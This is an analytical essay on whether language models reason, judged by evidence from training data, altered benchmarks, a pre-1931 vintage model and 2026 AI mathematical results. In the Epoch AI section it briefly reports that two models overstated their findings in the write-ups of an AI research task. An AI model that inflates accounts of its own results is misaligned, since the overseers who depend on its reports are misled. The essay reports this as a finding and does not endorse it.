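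*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates so that a program could fill in new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on these versions than on the originals. Adding an irrelevant clause reduced accuracy far more, by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

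Retrieval doesn't explain that mistake, because the models had no stored answer of 185. A better explanation is that the models used a shortcut. School problems rarely include a number the solution doesn't need, so a model can do well by using every number it reads. Both studies tested models that are now more than two years old.

### What people do with the altered riddles

When a problem has new numbers, a model that relies on memory has no stored answer to retrieve. The altered riddles of Fascendini and colleagues are a harder test, because the answer stored from training is now wrong. In one original riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and take one each, which is possible because they are only three people, a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so they can simply be four people who take one each.

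The models' scores alone can't rule out that accuracy dropped on altered questions only because the alteration made them harder, but comparing them with human scores can. The hundred adults did 30 points better on the altered riddles than on the originals, while the nine models did 34 points worse. Of the models' errors on the altered riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

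Still, the models responded to more than the form of a riddle. They gave a trick answer to 82.7% of the originals and 49.7% of the altered versions, which differ by a few words. A system that reacted to form alone would have given trick answers equally often to both. People adapted more than the models did, as their rate of trick answers fell from 63.3% to 11.6%.

The comparison also excluded trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, whereas some models could continue up to 43% of the originals almost word for word. A person who has heard the cowboy riddle many times might also answer "Friday is the horse" before noticing that the cowboy left on Monday. Comparing the models with people who knew the originals by heart would show how much of the difference comes from memory.

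Some altered riddles are worded in a way that encourages a trick answer. In one, a girl is holding an open book and reading it, and the question is how she is using it. The models also had to answer immediately and explain their answer in one sentence. Fascendini and colleagues consider the defence that looking for a trick is rational, since nearly everything that looks like a riddle has one. They reply that the models still failed to check whether this particular question needed one. This failure can fairly be called shallow generalization, at least for models answering without extended reasoning.

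### Newly set competitions

Competition organizers write new problems every year, often after a model's training has ended. In July 2025, an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Alexander Wei of OpenAI said the model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools and no internet. According to the website of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, a system called AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems on the Putnam, a North American university contest, while the competition was still running.

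Such results rule out a stored answer to the exact problem, but they are less convincing evidence that the training data contained no closely related problem. A good student must be able to solve a contest problem in an hour or two with standard techniques, so some older problem may well depend on the same idea. Under the broad definition that Spiesberger and colleagues used, that older problem would count as a semantic duplicate.

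### A model that stops at 1930

Researchers can be surer of what a model has not seen if they train it only on text written before a chosen historical date. Such a model is called a vintage model. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

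They also trained a second model on modern web pages, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation. The modern model did better on average on standard tests. Removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy.

The twins differ in text quality as well as subject matter, because talkie learned from scanned pages full of misread letters. In a separate experiment, the team trained models on machine-read pages and on human transcriptions of the same pages. With the same computation, models trained on the machine-read text reached only 30% of the performance of those trained on the transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Some of talkie's weakness therefore comes from misread text rather than the age of the books.

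One test used Python, a programming language that first appeared in 1991. The team put a few Python functions in the prompt as examples and gave vintage models of several sizes 100 attempts at each HumanEval problem, counting a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct. The vintage models did far worse than web-trained models of the same design, although they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Every correct program was either a single line, such as one that added two inputs, or a small edit to one of the examples.

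In the most successful case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues suggest that this shows an understanding of inverse functions.

A correct decoder in 100 attempts might show that talkie connected decoding with subtraction, but it could also be luck. If a model copied the encoder and changed the plus sign to a minus sign by chance in 2% of its attempts, it would produce a correct decoder at least once 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A better check would compare the probability that talkie gives to the minus sign with the probability of other edits of the same size, such as changing the 5 to a 6. If the minus sign were much more probable than the other edits, the model would have connected decoding with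 subtraction.

Talkie can't have retrieved the decoder from its training data, which almost certainly contained no Python. It took most of the program from the prompt and had to supply only the idea that decoding reverses encoding, which it could have learned from pre-1931 books on ciphers. This is a very limited form of transfer to an unfamiliar notation.

Talkie's failures on HumanEval are limited evidence about its reasoning, because a solution requires knowledge of Python as well as a method. A mathematician from 1930 with five examples of Python and no manual would also fail many of the problems. Talkie is also weak by current standards, even on questions about the past. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well models represent the past, it scored 20.3 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. The Python test shows what a small model can do without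 code in its training data, and a larger one might do much better.

### Later facts in the old text

Some text from after 1930 got into talkie's training data. Books can carry the wrong date, and old works can have modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered the documents with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but an earlier version with seven billion parameters could still give information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

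These leaks hardly matter for the Python test, since an editor's preface to a Victorian novel is unlikely to include code. They would matter a great deal for the tests people most want to run, because a single modern footnote could reveal the answer. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked, for example, whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

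Leaks may already affect one result. The team measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to talkie. Surprise rose after 1930, most sharply in the 1950s and 1960s. The rise may have been smaller in the 1930s and 1940s because those decades resembled the world described in talkie's training data, or because text about them had leaked into that data.

Post-training can also introduce modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues built their instruction data from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works, but they used Claude models to judge talkie's replies and hold practice conversations with it. The version without post-training is therefore better for testing what a vintage model can discover.

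Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. They estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model at the level of the original ChatGPT. The larger model does not seem to have appeared yet. *Chronologic*, from September, tested the 13-billion-parameter version. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), an October paper on Polish vintage models, describes two other projects, Ranke-4B (about 4 billion parameters) and TypewriterLM (about 7 billion).

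### Problems that nobody had solved

The answer to an open problem is not in the training data because nobody has found it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solve or make progress on 372 mathematical problems. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

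The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, includes a result about colouring every point of an infinite sheet of paper so that no two points exactly one centimetre apart have the same colour. Mathematicians knew that four colours were too few and seven were enough. The new result is that five are also too few.

A result like this is evidence against retrieval only if it is correct and new. Computers can check whether it is correct. The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers came with code for a computer-checkable proof. Some of the others needed correction. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. The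 error broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

### When the solution already existed

Lean cannot check whether a result is new. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that a model had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Within days, Thomas Bloom, who maintains the standard online list of these problems, pointed out that the model had only found solutions already in print. "Open" on his list meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The executive responsible then deleted the announcement. Mentat's *The redemption proof* recounts the episode.

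In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tried to prevent this kind of confusion with an exercise called First Proof. They chose ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not published, and gave AI systems a week to solve them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten. OpenAI first counted six as correct but later lowered the count to at least five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

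Even these precautions were not enough. A proof almost identical to the organizers' own solution of the ninth problem, one of OpenAI's five, already existed. An archived web page by Martin Hairer, one of the organizers, contained a sketch of a proof for the first problem. Specialists setting questions in their own fields can't guarantee that an answer is absent from the training data, so neither can a developer working through a list of 4,000 problems.

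A literature search done after a model solves a problem can show that a solution was available, but not that the model used it. Mathematicians often rediscover each other's theorems, and a model might do the same. Comparing the model's proof with the published one can help show which happened. If they share an odd choice of notation or the same unnecessary step, the model probably copied, whereas a different line of argument suggests that it didn't.

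A search that finds no existing solution is weaker evidence that the answer was not in the training data. The solution may be in an untranslated thesis, appear in another field under another name, or follow in two lines from a more general theorem that nobody had connected with the problem.

Large batches make such cases more likely. If 2% of the 4,000 problems, or 80, already had an overlooked solution, and the model found all 80 and made real progress on 292 others, about a fifth of its 372 results would be old. A literature search that caught four in five of the old solutions would still miss 16, about 5% of the remaining results. On these invented figures, most of the release would still be new, but a single obscure result from it would not be enough to support an argument.

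### Two problems that were too famous to overlook

People are much less likely to have overlooked a solution to a problem that a whole field has been watching. One such problem is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether any assignment of the variables meets every condition. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. Better algorithms had lowered this to 2^(cn) for smaller and smaller values of c, and the hypothesis was that c could never get arbitrarily close to zero.

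In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), states the result in its title. The exponent o(n) grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. If it grew like the square root of n, a puzzle with 10,000 variables would need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2^(10,000c), where c is the hypothesis's positive constant. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 without human input. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof in Lean.

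The training data would have pushed a model towards the opposite conclusion, that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Computer scientists had built many results on that assumption, so much text took it for granted. The sentence "the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false" was therefore unlikely, and McCoy and colleagues found that models tend to produce likely text when they are uncertain.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A simpler proof makes it easier to see which steps were already known and which were new. It can also make the discovery look more obvious than it was, because the people who simplified the proof already knew that the hypothesis was false and had an algorithm to work from.

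A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was proved with AI in November 2026, is even less likely to have been in the training data. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and a proof has carried a million-dollar prize since 2000, so anyone who had one had a strong reason to come forward. The web contained many supposed proofs, but they were wrong, so a model that could only retrieve would have reproduced a failed attempt.

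### A training method the models had not seen

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried something similar outside mathematics. Its *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a way of training AI systems that worked as well as a recent human method. Two of the models had not seen that method. Epoch measured how much of the human method's improvement each model achieved:

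share of the gain = (model's result − starting result) / (human result − starting result).

If the starting method scored 40 on some test and the human method scored 60, a model whose method scored 50 would have achieved half the gain. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models' write-ups overstated their findings. Two newer models that already knew of the human method did better, though they didn't fully solve the task either.

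The models did better when the answer was in their training data, but those models were newer and probably also more capable in general. Unlike the planting experiments, this test doesn't separate the two explanations, so it doesn't confirm that models only retrieve. Most human researchers with the same budget would probably also fail to develop a method good enough to attract Epoch's attention.

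The newer models' results also show that using a method takes more than having seen it described. Their training data described the answer, but they still had to write the code, choose the settings and find out why it didn't work.

The contrast with mathematics may have more to do with how easily ideas can be checked than with how novel they are. A model can check a step in a proof against the rules of logic at almost no cost. Testing an idea about training requires an experiment that costs money and gives a noisy result, so the model can make far fewer mistakes and still succeed.

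### Known steps, search and breadth

A new and correct proof can't have been retrieved whole, but parts of it may have been. Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*, quoting TechCrunch, describes an example from January 2026. The software engineer Neel Somani gave ChatGPT an open problem, and within 15 minutes it produced a full solution, which Somani then checked and formalized. While working on the problem, ChatGPT had found a 2013 forum post in which the mathematician Noam Elkies solved a similar one. Its proof differed from Elkies's in important ways, but the post gave it a very good starting point.

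Mathematicians also build almost every proof from known steps, so finding such steps in a model's proof doesn't distinguish the model from a mathematician. The hard part is choosing which steps to use. A ten-step proof with 1,000 known techniques available at each step has 10³⁰ possible sequences, far too many for any computer to try. If a model can narrow each choice to the five most promising techniques, about 10 million sequences remain, and if it can narrow each choice to two, 1,024 remain.

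In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in geometry that Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, drew attention to the role of search in this result in his post *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*. The post quotes Bloom, who helped to verify the result. On his account, the model found the counterexample partly by "persevering down the paths that a human may have dismissed". Bloom credits the model with superhuman patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques.

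Patient searching can't fully explain these results, because the searches were not very long. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result in the October release took about three hours of computation by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service. In *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Dent (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. For an earlier set of ten results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total. These figures may leave out failed attempts, and they don't include the trial and error of reinforcement learning, which taught the model what to try. But searches of this size could cover only a tiny fraction of the possible proofs, so the models must have learned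 to choose promising ones.

The ten earlier results also span fields as far apart as group theory, quantum complexity and cryptography. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that each problem had been open for at least a decade. A shortcut that works for only one type of question, such as using every number in a school problem, could not have solved them all.

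However, a model could succeed across many fields by learning either one general method or many narrow ones. GPT-4 could decode a few familiar ciphers without having a reliable method for the rest, and a model with thousands of such skills would look versatile. OpenAI's model made progress on fewer than one in ten of the problems it tried, so there are many failures to study. If, among problems of similar difficulty, the model succeeded more often in branches of mathematics with more training text, that would suggest it had learned many separate skills. Only OpenAI has the training data needed to make this comparison.

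## What a training data trace implies about reasoning

A training data trace shows where an answer came from, but people who ask whether a model reasons want to know how it produced the answer. The two questions are related because if a machine merely plays back an answer that someone else worked out, that person did the reasoning. The philosopher Ned Block made this point in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

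### Block's lookup machine

Block was attacking a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Some people treated the ability to pass as a definition of intelligence, which for Block means having thought or reason at all. He first improved the definition so that it no longer depended on how gullible the judge was. In his version, intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence:

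1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A team of programmers lists every one in which one party's replies are all sensible. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
2. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine picks at random one of the listed conversations that begin with A, and types its next sentence, B.
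3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its next sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

The machine always replies sensibly, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. That person's brilliant moves are not evidence that they can play chess.

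Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it came about, so good behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. Training data therefore matters to the dispute over reasoning, because a test score records only behaviour. If a model copied all its correct answers from text that people wrote, the score reflects their reasoning, and a trace can reveal the copying.

Nobody could build this machine. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. A real model with a trillion 16-bit parameters holds only 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so it can't contain a reply to every possible conversation. But a single stored answer to a slope exercise takes up almost no room, so a model's limited size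 doesn't show that it worked out that answer.

Block also sketched a more practical machine that combines fewer stored conversations with "a bag of tricks" like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which searched for keywords. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program might respond with a question about what else came to mind when they thought of their father. This hybrid is much closer to the mixture of retrieval and shallow generalization that sceptics suspect in language models.

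*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine matters, rather than its internal processes. This disagreement matters less in practice for language models than it might seem, because researchers often detect stored answers through behaviour, by altering a question and checking whether the model still gives the old answer.

### Why causal history is not enough

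In a footnote, Block considers a machine whose list of conversations came into existence by a cosmic accident, without any programmers. The machine would not be copying anyone, but it would be just as unintelligent, because all it does is search a list. Block also accepts that people could build a machine that learns and solves problems by general principles. That machine's intelligence would be its own. Whether a machine is intelligent depends on how it processes information, and its history is only evidence about that.

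A network can learn different methods from the same training data. Suppose a developer trains a small network to add hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2, using 100 of the 144 possible sums. The network could store the 100 answers in something like a table, or it could represent each hour as an angle, at 30° per hour, and add the angles. For 9 + 5, it would add 270° and 150° to get 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock.

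Suppose the network first retrieves answers from the table, then switches to computing them with angles later in training. Its training data and its answers to the 100 sums are the same before and after the switch, so counts and contamination checks would give identical results for both versions.

The switch would show up when the network began to get the other 44 sums right. But the network could also get some of them right with a simpler trick. If it had stored 5 + 9 = 2, it could answer 9 + 5 by swapping the numbers.

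To identify the method, an investigator has to change something inside the network. If the network adds angles, rotating the internal angle that represents the first number by 30° should move every answer forward by one hour. If it looks up answers in a table, damaging one entry should affect only one answer.

Real networks also change their methods while their training data stays the same. The small models that Chan and colleagues trained to compare countries first picked the more familiar name, then favoured the name in a particular position in the question, and finally compared areas. Du and colleagues found that their network computed the correct sum and then replaced it with a memorized wrong one, all within a single answer. A trace from that answer to the same wrong answer in the training data would have been accurate, but it would not have shown that the network had also done the addition.

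### Højer's objection to the word "reasoning"

Højer accepts that models produce text that looks like reasoning but argues that the word "reasoning" describes the process badly. The definitions Højer surveys mostly amount to thinking about something logically and systematically. Højer says researchers have come to use the word for a format in which the model writes out steps before its answer, whether or not a logical process produced them.

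Højer treats a language model as a Markov kernel, written κ, which is a function that assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, up to a maximum length. Training fits these probabilities to the data without enforcing logic, so Højer attributes any consistency in the model's output to the data.

Højer proposes two measures of how consistent a model is. The first takes a change t that preserves the logic of a text x, such as rewording it, and asks whether the model's predictions stay nearly the same:

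distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) ≤ ε.

Suppose a model answers 2 to the slope exercise with probability 0.95 and gives one other answer with probability 0.05. After we replace "slope" with "gradient", the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, (0.05 + 0.05)/2 = 0.05. A perfectly consistent model would have a distance of zero.

The other measure applies to rules of logic. Whenever a conclusion y follows from x by some rule, the model should give y a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is small.

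These are useful measures, but the kernel can't support the conclusion that models lack logical mechanisms. It specifies the probability of each output for each input, but not how the system computes the output. We could also describe a pocket calculator as a kernel that gives the right answer a probability of 1. Block's lookup machine and a person who gave the same replies with the same probabilities would have identical kernels, although only the person thinks.

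Højer is right that training doesn't guarantee logical consistency. But a model may still have learned a logical procedure, just as a student may learn algebra from a textbook that doesn't guarantee it. Højer would prefer to call what models do "inference", in the statistical sense of generalizing from a sample. That name would avoid some confusion, but it wouldn't show whether a model retrieved its answer, used a shortcut or applied a general method.

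### People and models make similar mistakes

Some sceptics claim only that models don't reason the way people do. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI doesn't "think" or "reason" like humans. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), Studdiford and Lupyan tested how far the difference goes in everyday situations.

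Researchers gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios with two possible completions. One reads: "Chicago is North of Ali. Ali turns around. Chicago is BLANK Ali." The right answer is "North of" rather than "South of", because turning around doesn't move Chicago. Other scenarios replaced the city with a nearby object such as a painting, which should make no difference to the answer.

People got only 71% of the answers right, where guessing would give 50%. On compass questions they scored 64% when the landmark was distant and 58% when it was nearby. Gemma-4-12b, an open model from Google, got 61% right overall. It tended to do worse on the same types of question as people did, with a correlation of 0.89 between its performance and people's accuracy across the 22 combinations of topic and question format.

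In a second group, people who got a question wrong often got it wrong again when they saw it later in the session, so carelessness doesn't explain the human errors.

But some of the "errors" may be sensible. When stew was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, fewer than 1% of people said the stew would get colder, the answer Studdiford and Lupyan counted as correct. When the story had coffee instead of stew, 79% said it would get colder. People heat stew on stoves, though, and a storyteller who mentions the stove right after the stew probably means someone is about to heat it. The researchers acknowledge that the scenarios are somewhat ambiguous.

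The researchers also looked inside the models, at their attention heads, the units that make up the attention layers. They wanted to know which heads responded to the relation in a scenario and which responded to the particular objects. The procedure had four steps:

1. Run the model on a scenario that begins "The painting is North of Ali".
2. Replace one head's output with its output for "The painting is South of Ali", which changes the correct answer, and measure how far the model's preference between the two completions shifts.
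3. Do the same with "The mountain is North of Ali", which leaves the correct answer unchanged. Heads that cause a larger shift here are content-sensitive, and heads that cause a larger shift in step 2 are abstraction-sensitive.
4. Switch off groups of each kind and see how well the model's answers still match people's.

Switching off the content-sensitive heads quickly made the model less like people. Switching off the abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models resemble people in these tasks because they match patterns, and that people probably do much the same.

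A training data trace can't provide this kind of internal evidence, but the evidence answers a limited question. The main measure was similarity to people, whose accuracy varied with the objects in the scenario, so it is not very surprising that heads which respond to objects matter for reproducing that variation. Switching off these heads also hurt the model's own accuracy more, but the statistical evidence for that difference was much weaker. The models also represented the abstract relations.

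### Does the sceptic's standard prove too much?

Studdiford and Lupyan dispute an argument sceptics often make, that language models don't reason because irrelevant details change their answers. Irrelevant details change people's answers too, and people reason at least sometimes, so such changes can't show that a system doesn't reason.

A sceptic can reply that the standard should apply to what people can do, not to everything they do. Studdiford and Lupyan point out that a person who says the painting is now south of Ali can stop, think again and see the mistake. This is fair, but sceptics then have to judge models by their best efforts too. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 90% on the scenarios and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, both well above the human average. The researchers could not look inside these more accurate models, so they don't know whether the models succeeded by more abstract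 means.

The sceptic can also accept the comparison and say that people often match patterns in everyday life but reason when they do mathematics. On this view, similarity between people and models in everyday tasks is no evidence that models reason in other tasks. Studdiford and Lupyan would accept much of this, since they argue that pattern matching suits everyday problems and that people use learned methods and pen and paper for formal ones.

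A third reply is that people and models behave differently on some tests. In the riddle experiment by Fascendini and colleagues, people did better when a small change removed the trick, while the models did worse. Pointing to similar human errors can't excuse that failure, though the models were answering without extended reasoning.

Block considered a similar challenge to his own argument, that people might turn out to process information exactly as his machine does. He said he might then have to call the machine intelligent, but that everything psychologists know suggests people don't work that way. The machine makes no mistakes, so his argument never relied on them.

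The "proves too much" objection therefore shows only that sensitivity to irrelevant details doesn't rule out reasoning, not that models reason.

### How far a finding should move someone

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a finding should make. For a hypothesis H and a finding E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the probability we gave the hypothesis beforehand (the prior), and P(E | H) is how probable the finding would be if the hypothesis were true. P(E) is the sum of P(E | H) × P(H) over all the hypotheses, which makes the new probabilities (the posteriors) add up to 1.

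Ruis and colleagues found that documents showing how to calculate a slope ranked highly for many slope questions, while documents containing the answers rarely did. Suppose this finding has a probability of 0.2 if the model retrieves its answers and 0.8 under each of the other hypotheses, and that we start with equal priors.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the finding | Product | Posterior |
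|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Shallow generalization | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Transferable procedure | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

The probability of retrieval falls by two-thirds, while shallow generalization and a transferable procedure remain equally probable. More findings of this kind would lower the probability of retrieval further but would never make either of the other two explanations more probable than the other.

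A sceptic might initially assign 45% to retrieval, 45% to shallow generalization and 10% to a transferable procedure. After the same finding, these become 17%, 68% and 15%. The sceptic's total for the two pattern-matching hypotheses falls only from 90% to 85%, because most of the probability that retrieval loses goes to shallow generalization. The sceptic should change their account of how models match patterns but can reasonably still believe that they do.

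A successful transfer test would shift both people's estimates much further. Suppose a model trained on murder mysteries becomes better at working out which of two machines caused a breakdown, and this result has a probability of 0.1 under retrieval, 0.2 under shallow generalization and 0.8 under a transferable procedure. The person who started with equal priors would now put the probability of a transferable procedure at 78%, and the sceptic would put it at 44%.

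These calculations assume that the method works. If the influence scores were meaningless, the finding by Ruis and colleagues would appear half the time regardless of what the model does. With an even chance that the scores are meaningless, the three probabilities become 0.35, 0.65 and 0.65, and the probability of retrieval falls from 33% to 21% instead of 11%.

Studies that share a weakness, such as the two influence studies that left out the attention layers, also shouldn't count as independent evidence.

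### What each finding predicts

The table applies this reasoning to the main kinds of evidence. "Likely" and "unlikely" describe how probable the finding would be if the hypothesis were true of the answers in question.

| Finding | Retrieval | Shallow generalization | Transferable procedure | Who should change their view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is higher on common numbers (Razeghi and colleagues) | Likely | Likely | Possible, if the model makes mistakes in carrying it out | People who think the model calculates equally well with all numbers |
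| Documents showing a method rank highly, and those with answers rarely do (Ruis and colleagues) | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | People who think the model stored whole solutions |
| Test questions were in the training data (OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified) | Certain, if the answers came from the test | Possible | Possible | People who trusted the score |
| Training on duplicates also raises scores on unseen items of the same test (Spiesberger and colleagues) | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | People who think leaks only help by supplying answers |
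| Models give trick answers to riddles without a trick (Fascendini and colleagues) | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | People who think models reason well without extended reasoning |
| Practice on meaningless symbols helps with different tasks (Jiang and colleagues) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Sceptics, but only somewhat, because the networks still had to train on each task |
| A model finds a correct proof for a famous open problem (the 3-SAT algorithm) | Almost impossible for the whole proof | Unlikely for a single shortcut | Possible | Sceptics, especially those who expect only retrieval |
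| Changing one internal quantity shifts the answers to many different-looking problems as predicted (hypothetical) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Sceptics |

Most findings that come directly from training data separate retrieval from the other two hypotheses, shallow generalization and a transferable procedure. To tell those two apart, researchers usually have to change the form of the problem or look inside the model.

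If Ruis and colleagues had found the opposite, that answers usually ranked highly and methods rarely did, someone with equal priors should have raised their probability for retrieval from 33% to 67%. Someone who would have kept the same view after either result can't count the actual result as evidence for that view.

### What people said would change their minds

Few participants in this debate have named a finding about training data that would change their view on whether language models reason. Most of their public commitments are bets on what AI systems will achieve.

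The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed several bets about what AI will be able to do. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) listed tasks for a wager, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and converting written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, from December 2024, describes a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks, and Brundage bet that AI would manage at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If it does, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if it doesn't, Brundage gives $20,000.

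That bet is about how general AI is, and only indirectly about whether it reasons. If a model reasoned well about mathematics but wrote poor screenplays, Brundage could still lose the bet. The task closest to the 2026 results is again converting written proofs, and one proposed standard for it was success on 20 papers out of 20. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't meet that standard because Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, with no written version to convert.

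Someone who gives examples of failure commits to less than someone who sets tasks with a deadline. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, an earlier reply to a critic, Marcus agreed that newer models had improved on mistakes he and a colleague had collected, but pointed out that some remained. One involved a lawyer with stained suit trousers who decides to wear a bathing suit to court.

Since 1998, Marcus has also argued that neural networks can generalize within the distribution of their training data but tend to break down outside it. To test this claim against a new proof, someone would have to say beforehand which problems lie outside the distribution. Otherwise a critic could explain any success by saying the problem must have been inside it.

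After OpenAI released results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence) or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data that doesn't generalize beyond mathematics. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little about the training, the procedure and the failure rate for anyone to tell which. The failure rate is now roughly known, but the training data are still secret.

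Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but objected to drawing broad conclusions from it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he stressed that Alpöge, an expert mathematician, had guided Claude for months. He also pointed out that the work relied on Lean and its library of more than two million lines of checked mathematics. He compared the work to the chess computer Deep Blue, whose brute-force approach didn't carry over to much else.

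The objection about guidance is reasonable for the Riemann proof, because outsiders can't tell how many of the decisive ideas came from Alpöge. De Toffoli and Duede say that human contributions were also in dispute after OpenAI's September proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids. But the objection doesn't apply to the 3-SAT algorithm, because Claude found its core without human input.

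Lean's role is also a limited objection to the claim that the model reasoned, because a proof checker rejects invalid steps but something still has to propose valid ones. Lean's role is a better reason to doubt that the same success will follow in medicine or business, where no such checker exists. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that verification-based methods would help more in mathematics than elsewhere, and the results so far fit that prediction.

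Marcus also called the proof "hardly elegant" because it was 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later said the figure was a joke and the true length was 60,000 pages. Even that is far too long for anyone to have extracted the proof's main ideas yet. Marcus said he had heard of no new techniques in it. By contrast, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credited OpenAI's October papers with "clever new ideas".

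Fewer kinds of evidence could count against Højer's position. Even if a model scored perfectly on both of Højer's consistency measures, Højer says this would show only that the kernel is stable. A mathematical proof is also only an output, so it presumably wouldn't count either. Evidence about a model's internal mechanisms might count, since the argument is about how models work, but Højer doesn't say what evidence would be enough.

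Aaronson's post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mocked the best-known slogan of the pattern-matching camp, but many readers missed the irony and accused Aaronson of belittling the models. The proof is strong evidence against the literal claim that a model haphazardly stitches words together, since a haphazard process would almost never produce a long, valid proof. It is weaker evidence against the view that a model combines many narrow skills, especially with an expert guiding it.

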